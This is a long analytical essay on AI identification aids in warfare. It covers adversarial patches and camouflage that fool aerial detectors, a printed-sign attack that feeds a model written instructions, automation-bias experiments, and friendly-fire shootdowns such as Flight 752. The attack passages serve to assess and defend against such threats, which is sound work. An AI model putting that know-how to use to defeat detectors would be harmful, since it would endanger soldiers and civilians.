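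*ARMOR* (2026), which deals with hiding cars from an overhead camera, distinguishes two tests. In the transfer test, the attacker designs a roof patch without knowing about the defence. In the defence-aware test, the attacker has the defended network's parameters and optimises the patch against them. The second test better indicates how the defence would fare against a determined enemy.

Assuming that an attacker knows the model's exact parameters can be too pessimistic for a particular battle, since few enemies will have them. But a military defence that relies on keeping them secret is weak, because drones crash behind enemy lines, and an enemy who recovers one with its software intact may be able to test attacks on it for months.

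### A field threat or a laboratory effect?

Du and colleagues concluded that physical attacks are "a realistic threat" to aerial detectors. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case against this view in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study. They examined attacks that hide objects from US military AI and found many "operationally infeasible" because the attacker needs to know too much and the methods are impractical. Older techniques that don't target AI can be more effective. They add that combining different sensors and image resolutions reduces the risk further.

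Later experiments support much of this. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that a printed patch weakened with distance, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that camouflage an army could realistically apply to vehicles was less effective at fooling detectors than unrestricted patterns. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) shows that researchers can create conditions in which existing patches reliably fail.

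The RAND argument is weaker for attacks that use printed text. Ling and colleagues needed only a sign, with no special pattern and no access to the target system. The RAND study, published more than three years earlier, concerned hiding objects rather than giving a model written instructions. The threat therefore depends heavily on the type of model, since a detector that outputs only boxes and labels cannot follow written instructions.

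Sceptics can also point to distribution shift, the difference between the images a network was trained on and those it processes in use. Fog, snow, a new camera or unfamiliar terrain can cause it without any enemy action. In Woo and Lee's test, simulated weather alone cut the detector's score from 56 to 34. An optimised roof patch did more than twice as much damage, but only to cars that carried one, while bad weather affects every car in view. Very roughly, 44% of the cars would need patches to match the weather's overall effect. This comparison may overstate the sceptics' case, because some of the simulated weather was extreme, including darkening that could turn an image almost black.

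In June 2026, Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported that Russian military vehicles had appeared in vivid patterns resembling First World War dazzle camouflage, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explained in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images on which the classifier trained. On his account, the Russians were deliberately creating distribution shift, which they could do without knowing anything about the network. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until the Ukrainians retrained the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks. Photographs of the trucks do not show whether the paint saved any of them.

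DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown. This reflects a lack of testing as much as any weakness in the attacks. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a DARPA programme on the problem, said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use on the battlefield. The programme aims to build a team that will attack such systems with adversarial patterns, physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would have to consider several sensors at once, including cameras, lidar and thermal imaging.

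To settle the dispute, tests would need to compare an optimised pattern with a random one of the same size, on a complete system that the attackers had not practised on, at its real operating distances. If physical attacks are a serious threat in the field, the optimised pattern should still do much more damage than the random one. If they are mainly a laboratory effect, the gap should almost vanish, and both patterns should matter less than a change of season or camera. The tests on commercial cars come closest to this, and their results mostly support the sceptics. But Wang and colleagues did not try random patterns, the cars were not military systems, and nobody tried to improve the attacks after the first failure, as an enemy would.

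## Do people notice when an identification aid is wrong?

When an enemy's trick or an ordinary fault causes a classifier to give a wrong label, a person may still catch the mistake before anyone fires. Psychologists have tested how often people catch such mistakes by giving them identification aids that are sometimes wrong. The aids helped when they were right, but people also accepted some wrong identifications and ignored some correct ones.

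### Seeing better or firing more readily

If soldiers with a new aid shoot more of the enemies they meet, the aid may have made them better at telling friend from foe, or only more willing to shoot at anyone. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

The theory treats each target as giving the observer a certain amount of evidence that it is hostile. Enemies give more evidence than friends on average, but the amount varies from target to target, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The observer fires when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

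*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A negative *c* means the observer fires readily, and a positive *c* means the observer is cautious. The figures below are made up.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier without an aid | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
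| Same soldier, firing more readily | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Same soldier, seeing better | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

An army that counted only enemies killed could not distinguish between the soldiers in the last two rows, even though the one in the middle row shoots more than four times as many friendly troops as the one in the last row.

### How much should a soldier rely on silence?

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an IFF system for individual soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friend's helmet replies. As with aircraft IFF, the lack of a reply does not prove that a target is hostile.

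A soldier should still fire more readily at a silent target, and signal detection theory shows how much more readily. Suppose a soldier with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, never shoots at anyone who replies, and considers shooting a friend as bad as missing an enemy. The best value of *c* for silent targets is then the natural logarithm of (silent friends ÷ enemies), divided by *d′*.

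| Friends whose transponder replies | Best *c* for silent targets | Friends shot | Enemies missed | Chance that a silent friend is shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no aid) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16% |
| 50% | −0.35 | 13 | 9 | 26% |
| 75% | −0.69 | 9 | 5 | 38% |

The better aid saves lives on both counts, but a friend with a dead transponder is more than twice as likely to be shot as they would be if nobody had an aid, even though the soldier is using the aid perfectly. Over-reliance means lowering the threshold further than the aid's reliability justifies, and under-reliance means not lowering it far enough.

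### Aids that work and aids that lag

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested 24 people from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities. Participants guarded a checkpoint in a modified version of the video game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, uniforms, walk and whether they were aiming their rifles. Each person played in three conditions: without an aid, with a rifle identify-friend-foe (IFF) device that showed a blue light for a friend, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots.

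Both aids raised the hit rate, reduced shots at friends and increased sensitivity, and neither was significantly better than the other. They differed in their effect on bias. People were cautious without an aid, close to neutral with the IFF and somewhat inclined to fire with the map. A second experiment did not reproduce the map result, so it may have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, with another 24 people, the dots on the map lagged 10 seconds behind the soldiers they represented. A soldier walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in that time, which is enough to make him look like somebody without a dot. People still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay made no difference. The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so people may have carried over habits, but the result is still discouraging.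 Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

In the experiment, the delay made people more willing to fire but did not significantly reduce their sensitivity. By the formula above, having more false alarms at the same hit rate means lower sensitivity, so sensitivity probably did fall and the experiment was too small to confirm it.

People coped better when they could see the source of the uncertainty. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Bryant and Smith varied how friends and enemies looked and behaved (*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, 2009). People became much more cautious when friends had unreliable features. A person can see that a friend's uniform is unfamiliar but can't tell an old dot on a map from a new one.

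Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, used a more realistic setting. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their view by different amounts. The identification aid on their rifles was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. One possible explanation is that soldiers relied more on the aid when they could see less. Neither factor significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, but with only 12 soldiers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Using the aid did not slow them down in practice.

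### Following bad advice, ignoring good advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) measured both in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had no aid, and the others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The misuse rate was 27% and the disuse rate was 13%, and misuse was more common at all three levels of accuracy.

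That does not mean misuse caused more mistakes. Suppose the 27% refers to slides on which the aid was wrong and the 13% to slides on which it was right, and both rates apply to every aid. With the 90% aid, 100 slides would then produce about three errors from following bad advice and 12 from ignoring good advice. With the 60% aid, it would be about 11 and eight. The share of errors that come from ignoring good advice would therefore rise as the aid became more accurate.

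Some of these errors would have happened without the aid, because camouflaged soldiers are hard to see and a student could have made the same mistake alone. The task also tested only detection, so students didn't have to decide which side a soldier was on.

Distrust can be a sensible response to an aid that raises many false alarms. Designers of automated target recognition, software that picks out possible targets in sensor data, usually set it to flag anything suspicious so that it misses as little as possible. In a thesis on underwater mine detection, Knocton notes that the resulting false alarms tend to reduce operators' trust in the software and reliance on it. In Knocton's own experiment, people who had not been told the false-alarm rate evidently noticed the false alarms, because their response bias changed with how many the software raised. If only 18% of alarms are real, as with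 the imaginary classifier for the 2003 war, an operator is right to doubt each alarm but will therefore doubt the real ones too.

### Advice from an AI about enemy aircraft

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their 2024 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

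In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice aircraft, they saw ten more for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

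After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change that answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18% | 8% |
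| Agree that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagree | +27 points | −7 points |

The second row covers only the five easier aircraft, for which people could have checked the AI's advice against a guide. It probably understates how often the AI misled people, because anyone whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to switch from. The cadets probably started with the right answer more often than the other group, so the true difference between the groups may be larger.

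The difference between the cadets and the public may also partly reflect skill at the task. In practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, members of the public got 52% right, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been an inability to do the task. The cadets still have a clear advantage after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

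Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education, including its teaching about AI, may explain the advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the role of AI teaching, since neither people's knowledge and experience of AI nor their stated attitude to it predicted how often they followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in many other ways. They were mostly men, had passed a selective admissions process, took the test three years after the public did, and had volunteered in return for a little course credit.

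The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people whose first answer was already right. The AI was right in about half the trials, so people kept their first answer in about 90% of the trials with correct advice. In most of these trials they probably already agreed with the AI, so the figure is weak evidence that distrust was far more common than over-reliance.

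Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but the result is hard to interpret. It was reasonable for the cadets to listen to an adviser described as tested, but the description was false, since both kinds of adviser were right equally often. The Army had likewise told its Patriot crews to trust the system.

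Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, though the source of the advice did matter in the full nine-country sample.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger over-reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). People briefly saw images and had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at the image again, so unlike the cadets they could not check the advice. People probably over-rely most when they have little evidence of their own.

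Real examples of harmful distrust are harder to find. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, saying the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner, but the official record doesn't support this. Aegis had the right data but did not label the aircraft an airliner. The captain's adviser did not look at his read-out, so he had not decided to distrust it.

### Does it help to know how reliable the aid is?

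Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with a simulated version of the rifle IFF. They told some people how reliable its feedback was and left others to work it out. They measured reliance by comparing each person's response bias with the best possible bias, as in the example of the 100 friends and 100 enemies. According to Bryant, people were poor at estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, but those who were told the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately.

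The experiment also shows why questionnaires about trust can mislead designers about how much people rely on an aid. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the link between believing it was reliable and relying on it was weak. In a follow-up, changing how the aid switched on and how it displayed its answer altered people's trust but generally not their reliance.

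Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then showed the aid's reliability on the display itself, either as a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell or as a proportion. They also compared putting this information in the same symbol as the identification with showing it separately. Bryant reports that the dimming graphic increased sensitivity, while the combined symbol led to more appropriate reliance. This is some of the best evidence that a display can improve performance as well as stated trust. Other experiments with reliability displays have had mixed results, and in some of them people still did not rely on the aid appropriately.

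Knowing the reliability helped here, but a warning about the 10-second delay did not, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that a soldier who knows that two-thirds of silent targets are hostile can act on that number directly, while one who knows that the map is 10 seconds old still has to work out where each friend has gone since, while deciding whether to shoot. If so, telling users about a fault isn't enough. A map could also show the effect of the delay by expanding each dot into a circle covering everywhere the friend might now be. The experiments did not test this.

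Even an accurate reliability figure for silent targets depends on the base rate, so it goes out of date when the mix of friends and enemies changes. In the earlier example where half the friends reply, two-thirds of silent targets are hostile. With 1,000 friends to every 100 enemies, 500 friends would be silent and only one silent target in six would be hostile, though the device would be working as before. It would be safer to display the share of friends who fail to reply and to estimate the base rate separately.

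There is even less direct evidence for explanations, since none of the combat-identification experiments described here tested them. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (2026) that the usual explanations of AI decisions suit urgent physical work poorly, partly because they are often designed for people who can study them afterwards. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make people check the AI's answer. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

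Training is also largely untested. Greitzer and Andrews proposed a research agenda for training soldiers to resist false expectations, but reported no results. The comparison of cadets with the public cannot show whether training helps, because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and may differ from the public in other ways. A proper test would train half of a group of similar soldiers and then give everyone an aid that sometimes fails.

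### How closely do the experiments resemble war?

The stress in these experiments was mild. Kogler's soldiers fired real bullets, but no one shot at them, and most of the other participants sat at computers. In the Canadian project, 28 army reservists played a similar game after reading descriptions of their situation, some of which warned of a general threat. The warnings made them slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutrals for enemies and did not significantly improve their hit rate. This agrees with what happened to the crews who expected an attack, although reading a paragraph on a screen is much less stressful than receiving a missile warning.

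The mixture of targets was even less realistic. In Bryant and Smith's game, a friend walked every path that an enemy did, so about half of the targets were hostile. If friends and enemies are equally common and both kinds of error are equally harmful, an excellent observer with a sensitivity of 4 does best with a neutral threshold, catching 98% of enemies and mistaking 2.3% of friends for enemies. At the 2003 ratio of 4,556 friendly flights to each missile, the same threshold would produce more than 100 false alarms for every missile. The best threshold at that ratio would be so strict that the observer would catch only 46% of enemies. The visual-search studies described earlier suggest that people become more cautious when targets are rare, but they don't show how an aid would affect this.

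The aids also failed far more often than a real one should. Kahn and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, and Dzindolet and colleagues' best aid was wrong on about one slide in ten. People who regularly see an aid fail have a reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Commander Carlson's deference to USS Vincennes's Aegis system fits this finding. The laboratory rates may therefore understate how often people would accept a wrong answer from a mature system that almost never fails.

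Testing directly whether people notice very rare mistakes would be hard. If an aid misidentified one friendly aircraft in 20,000, roughly Patriot's rate per flight in 2003, an experiment would need about 400,000 friendly aircraft to produce 20 mistakes. At ten aircraft per person, as in the West Point study, that would take 40,000 people, and none of them would use the aid long enough to learn to trust it.

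## What can a human override achieve in seconds or minutes?

A person who notices that a machine has mislabelled something still has to stop the weapon in time, by vetoing a launch or refusing to approve it.

### Four steps to a successful override

The operator has to notice that something may be wrong, have information that the machine lacks or ignores, draw the right conclusion from it, and act before the deadline. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The examples below use made-up figures for real failures.

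| Step | Chance of success, if earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far | A case where this step failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a possible problem | 90% | 90% | Vincennes: the adviser passed on reports without looking at his read-out |
| Have information the machine lacks | 50% | 45% | Tornado: the battery had no data link to other units |
| Reach the right conclusion | 80% | 36% | Black Hawks: the pilots looked and saw Hinds |
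| Act before the deadline | 70% | 25% | Gettysburg: the lawyer saw friendly markings, but no order came for almost five minutes |

An operator who is fairly good at most of this would still stop only about one wrong attack in four. If more time raised the last figure from 70% to 90%, the share of wrong attacks stopped would rise from 25% to 32%. Raising the chance of having useful information from 50% to 90% would help more, bringing the share to 45%.

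Adding a second person also helps less than it seems. If two such operators succeeded or failed independently, at least one of them would stop 44% of wrong attacks. But if they share a display, they lack the necessary information in the same half of cases, and the figure falls to 38%. The figure can't exceed 50%, however many people watch that display. The larger battalion team that the Army tried after the Patriot shootdowns is therefore useful mainly for its extra sources of information.

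### What can an operator add to the machine's label?

An operator who sees only the word "hostile" has nothing to check it against. The hypothetical classifier for the 2003 war raised 50 alarms, 41 of them false. If an uneasy operator vetoed a quarter of them at random, the effect would be about the same as switching the system off for a quarter of the time. It would spare about ten friendly aircraft but let about two missiles through, and still only 18% of the remaining alarms would be real.

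To do better, the operator needs evidence that is not in the label. The Patriot battery in southern Iraq that held its fire had checked whether its target was moving as fast as a missile. Such raw data can expose a bad classification rule, but if the sensor itself is wrong, the operator needs a separate source, such as another unit's radar or a call to the airfield.

Operators can also veto correct attacks. Suppose missing a missile is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and an operator stops a quarter of the 41 wrong attacks. The operator then does more good than harm only if they veto fewer than about 11% of the nine correct ones.

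### How much time did people have?

| Incident | Time | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Just under four minutes from the captain's first report of a threat to launch | Ten radio warnings, but no check of the altitude |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No deadline | One pass each, with two to four seconds of looking |
| Tornado, 2003 | Under ten seconds, one minute or three minutes, depending on the account | Relied on the computer's label |
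| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | An order to ready the launchers, which let the computer fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds from detection to launch | One failed call to command |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two missiles within about a minute | Almost five minutes before an order to cease fire or break off |

A few more minutes would have helped the F-15 pilots or the Vincennes crew only if they had used the time for a different kind of check. On the Vincennes, reading the altitude off a console would have taken far less time than issuing the radio warnings.

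The table contains only failures, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate for overrides. A crew that decides not to fire rarely prompts an inquiry. The southern Patriot battery's restraint is public knowledge because a journalist had sources in the Army.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, to retaliate for the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterstrike, Iran put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units around Tehran. A little over four hours later, one of these units shot down Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's Imam Khomeini airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

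Iran denied shooting down Flight 752 for three days before blaming human error. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) sets out the sequence of events, and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines Iran's account. The Canadian team could use classified intelligence but had no access to the crash site or the witnesses. Canada was not neutral either, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking compensation.

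According to the Iranian investigators, the missile unit moved and its crew then failed to realign the system with north. The investigators first put the error at 107 degrees and later corrected it to 105. The airliner was approaching the unit from the airport, to the south-east, but on the operator's screen it seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, and to be heading for Tehran.

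The operator detected the target at 6:13:56 a.m. At 6:14:21 he tried to report it to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. After 20 seconds without an answer, he fired a missile, which exploded near the aircraft 18 seconds later. His radar was still tracking the target, so he fired again 30 seconds after the first launch. These times are accurate to within about three seconds.

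General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". The timeline shows about 45 seconds between detection and launch, and no event that forced a decision within ten seconds. Hajizadeh also said that the air-defence network had warned units several times of incoming cruise missiles. An operator who believed those warnings might well have thought he had very little time.

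A rule barred operators from firing if they could not reach the coordination centre. The Government of Canada team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator broke this rule, but could not confirm that he had tried to call the centre. Iranian officials suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked his message. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overload more plausible.

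Other parts of the military had been approving every departure from the airport since about 4 a.m. to prevent such a mistake, and had cleared Flight 752 almost 20 minutes before the launch. The Canadian team could not find out whether anyone passed such clearances on to the missile units. Even if someone had, the operator might not have connected an airliner leaving from the south-east with a target in the south-west.

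Misalignment shifts a target's direction on the screen but not its height or speed, so those would have been better clues. Flight 752 was climbing normally, whereas cruise missiles usually fly low. Its transponder was also working, though the Iranian investigators did not say whether the missile unit could receive the signal.

The unit may have had earlier chances to catch the fault. Four airliners left the same airport between 5:00 and 5:39 that morning, and each would have appeared in the wrong place on the misaligned radar. The Canadian team concluded that the unit's commanders very likely missed many chances to spot the error. Iran claimed that the unit had been on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, in which case its crew would have seen none of those departures. The Canadians doubted this because few armies would leave a unit on standby while expecting an attack,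 but they were inferring from normal practice and had no log of what the unit did.

Iran's final report concentrated on the operator and treated the military's wider conduct as outside its scope. The Canadian team put more weight on the decision to keep Tehran's airspace open to airliners while missile units beside the airport were on high alert. Iran had assessed the risk of misidentification there as low. This criticism is not based entirely on hindsight, because the US aviation authority had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace two and a half hours before the flight left, citing the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification".

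### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In a 2004 email about the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's study of the shootdowns.

Hawley's answer was discouraging, because staying alert through long periods when nothing happens is hard and stressful, and a system that has performed well for months makes checking seem unnecessary. About 60 batteries made two wrongful launches between them in the 2003 war, so the average battery would have had to fight some 30 such wars to make one.

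When something goes wrong, a supervisor is less prepared to act than someone who has been doing the job by hand. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has been tracking aircraft all along already has much of this awareness, but a supervisor may have to build it in the minute of panic, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

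Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for the range between manual control and fully reliable automation. In this range, a person must still step in at critical moments, but the automation works well enough that the person is badly prepared to do so.

When operators have only seconds or minutes to override the software, a small improvement in its accuracy can let more errors through. Suppose software labels 1% of friendly aircraft hostile and operators catch half of these errors, so 0.5% get through. Better software cuts the error rate to 0.8%, but the operators relax and catch only a quarter of the errors, so 0.6% get through. If the software's error rate fell to 0.1%, fewer errors would get through than before, even if the operators caught none.

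One remedy is to keep people working on part of the task. Hawley and colleagues describe Thomas Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, and trading control, in which one takes over from the other. A Patriot crew that switches to automatic mode is trading control and has to decide when to take it back. Sharing control keeps the crew familiar with the situation but is somewhat slower.

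Simulators can also expose crews to failures they would rarely see in service. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to simulate. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The same modes in two services

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. The two systems offer much the same choices. People can identify tracks by hand, let the computer identify them and recommend targets, or let it fire unless someone stops it.

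Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training emphasised rote drills. On Aegis ships, several sailors take part in identifying a track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. A veto is more useful to such a crew because its members already know the track and have a reason to doubt the machine.

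The difference narrows under time pressure. According to the same Navy manual, if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is close to the reasoning that led to the loss of the Tornado.

The accident record does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. One Aegis cruiser shot down Flight 655, and another shot down the F/A-18 over the Red Sea a month after the comparison appeared. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system has tracked, and Patriot deals with more ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. They also write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the wrong identification. Hawley's account conflicts with this, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, even the stronger form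 of human control added little when the crew had learned to trust the system without question.

### When hesitation kills

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The sailors had tracked the jet and challenged it by radio but did not fire at it. The ship's Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, was on standby.

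The crew's caution was understandable because Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran but had not attacked an American warship, so the base rate favoured holding fire. The American crew missed the threat, and Iraq called the attack a mistake, which would mean its pilot misidentified the ship too.

Kahn and colleagues cite the attack on Stark as background to the Vincennes shootdown a year later. A captain who remembered the 37 deaths on Stark had good reason to fire sooner, so Stark's failure to recognize a real threat may have contributed to the false alarm on Vincennes.

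Saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive together, further strengthen the case against overrides. If 20 missiles arrive over two minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, the operator can check only six. The battery must either fire at the other 14 without a check or let them hit their targets. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that situation.

An override also helps much less when most alarms are real. In the earlier example of a night attack, a battery faced five missiles and 20 friendly jets, and 99.6% of its alarms were correct. If a missed missile is again ten times as bad as a lost jet, an operator who stops a quarter of the wrong launches must veto fewer than about one in 10,000 correct launches to do more good than harm, and no crew is that reliable.

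Advocates of automation can therefore fairly say that a human veto is a bad idea during a mass attack, but someone has to recognise that such an attack is under way. The operator near Tehran thought he was facing a mass attack when the only aircraft in front of him was an airliner.

### Deciding earlier

Commanders can make many of the same judgments hours before an attack, when they have time to consult other people.

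People can restrict where, when and at what kinds of target a weapon may fire automatically. Restrictions on the kind of target are the weakest, because the machine applies them using its own classification of the target, as in the Tornado case. A machine can check the time, and usually a target's position, without identifying the target. But a no-fire zone around Tehran's airport would probably not have saved Flight 752, because the misaligned system showed the aircraft in the wrong part of the sky.

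Another option is to make not firing the default. Iran's rules did this, but the launcher could fire without approval. Engineers could build the rule into the equipment, so that missiles stay locked until a code arrives from headquarters. But an enemy could then disarm a battery by jamming its communications, and an overloaded network might do the same just as an attack began. The Army's Weapon Safe control, which requires the crew's consent to each launch, avoids this problem because it needs no link to headquarters, but it would not have stopped the Iranian operator, who wanted to fire.

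Closing the airspace protects airliners even when identification fails, because an aircraft on the ground cannot be mistaken for a cruise missile. Iran stopped traffic on four airways near the Iraqi border at about 5:15 on the morning Flight 752 was shot down, so it could evidently act at short notice. Doing the same at Tehran would have delayed some flights but kept Flight 752 at the gate. An alarm is also more likely to be real when fewer innocent aircraft are in the sky. Iran defended its decision to keep the airspace open by citing its experience of doing so during its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

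Military aircraft have to fly during a war, so they need safe corridors. The corridors work only if planners account for nearby missile batteries, which they had not done for the Tornado. An enemy who discovers a corridor can also use it.

### What do the rules on human control require?

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. When the revision came out, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

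The directive's wording lets commanders exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where and when to use a weapon. The Cove quotes similarly flexible wording from British doctrine, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and from NATO's principles, which call for "clear human responsibility". None of these phrases sets a minimum decision time or specifies what the person must be able to see. Hawley had seen the effect of such vagueness in air defence, where an older requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

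On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the American directive within 90 days to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also raised the possibility that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming an ally so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

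Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and criticized the lack of a settled meaning even for the term "autonomous weapons". The 90 days ran out in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is working to internal deadlines for the new command.

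The United States and China have also made statements about human control, but these create no detailed obligations. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Human involvement is also a low standard for preventing misidentification, since humans identified Flight 752 as a threat and fired both missiles.

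## Do the lessons of war apply to civilian AI perception?

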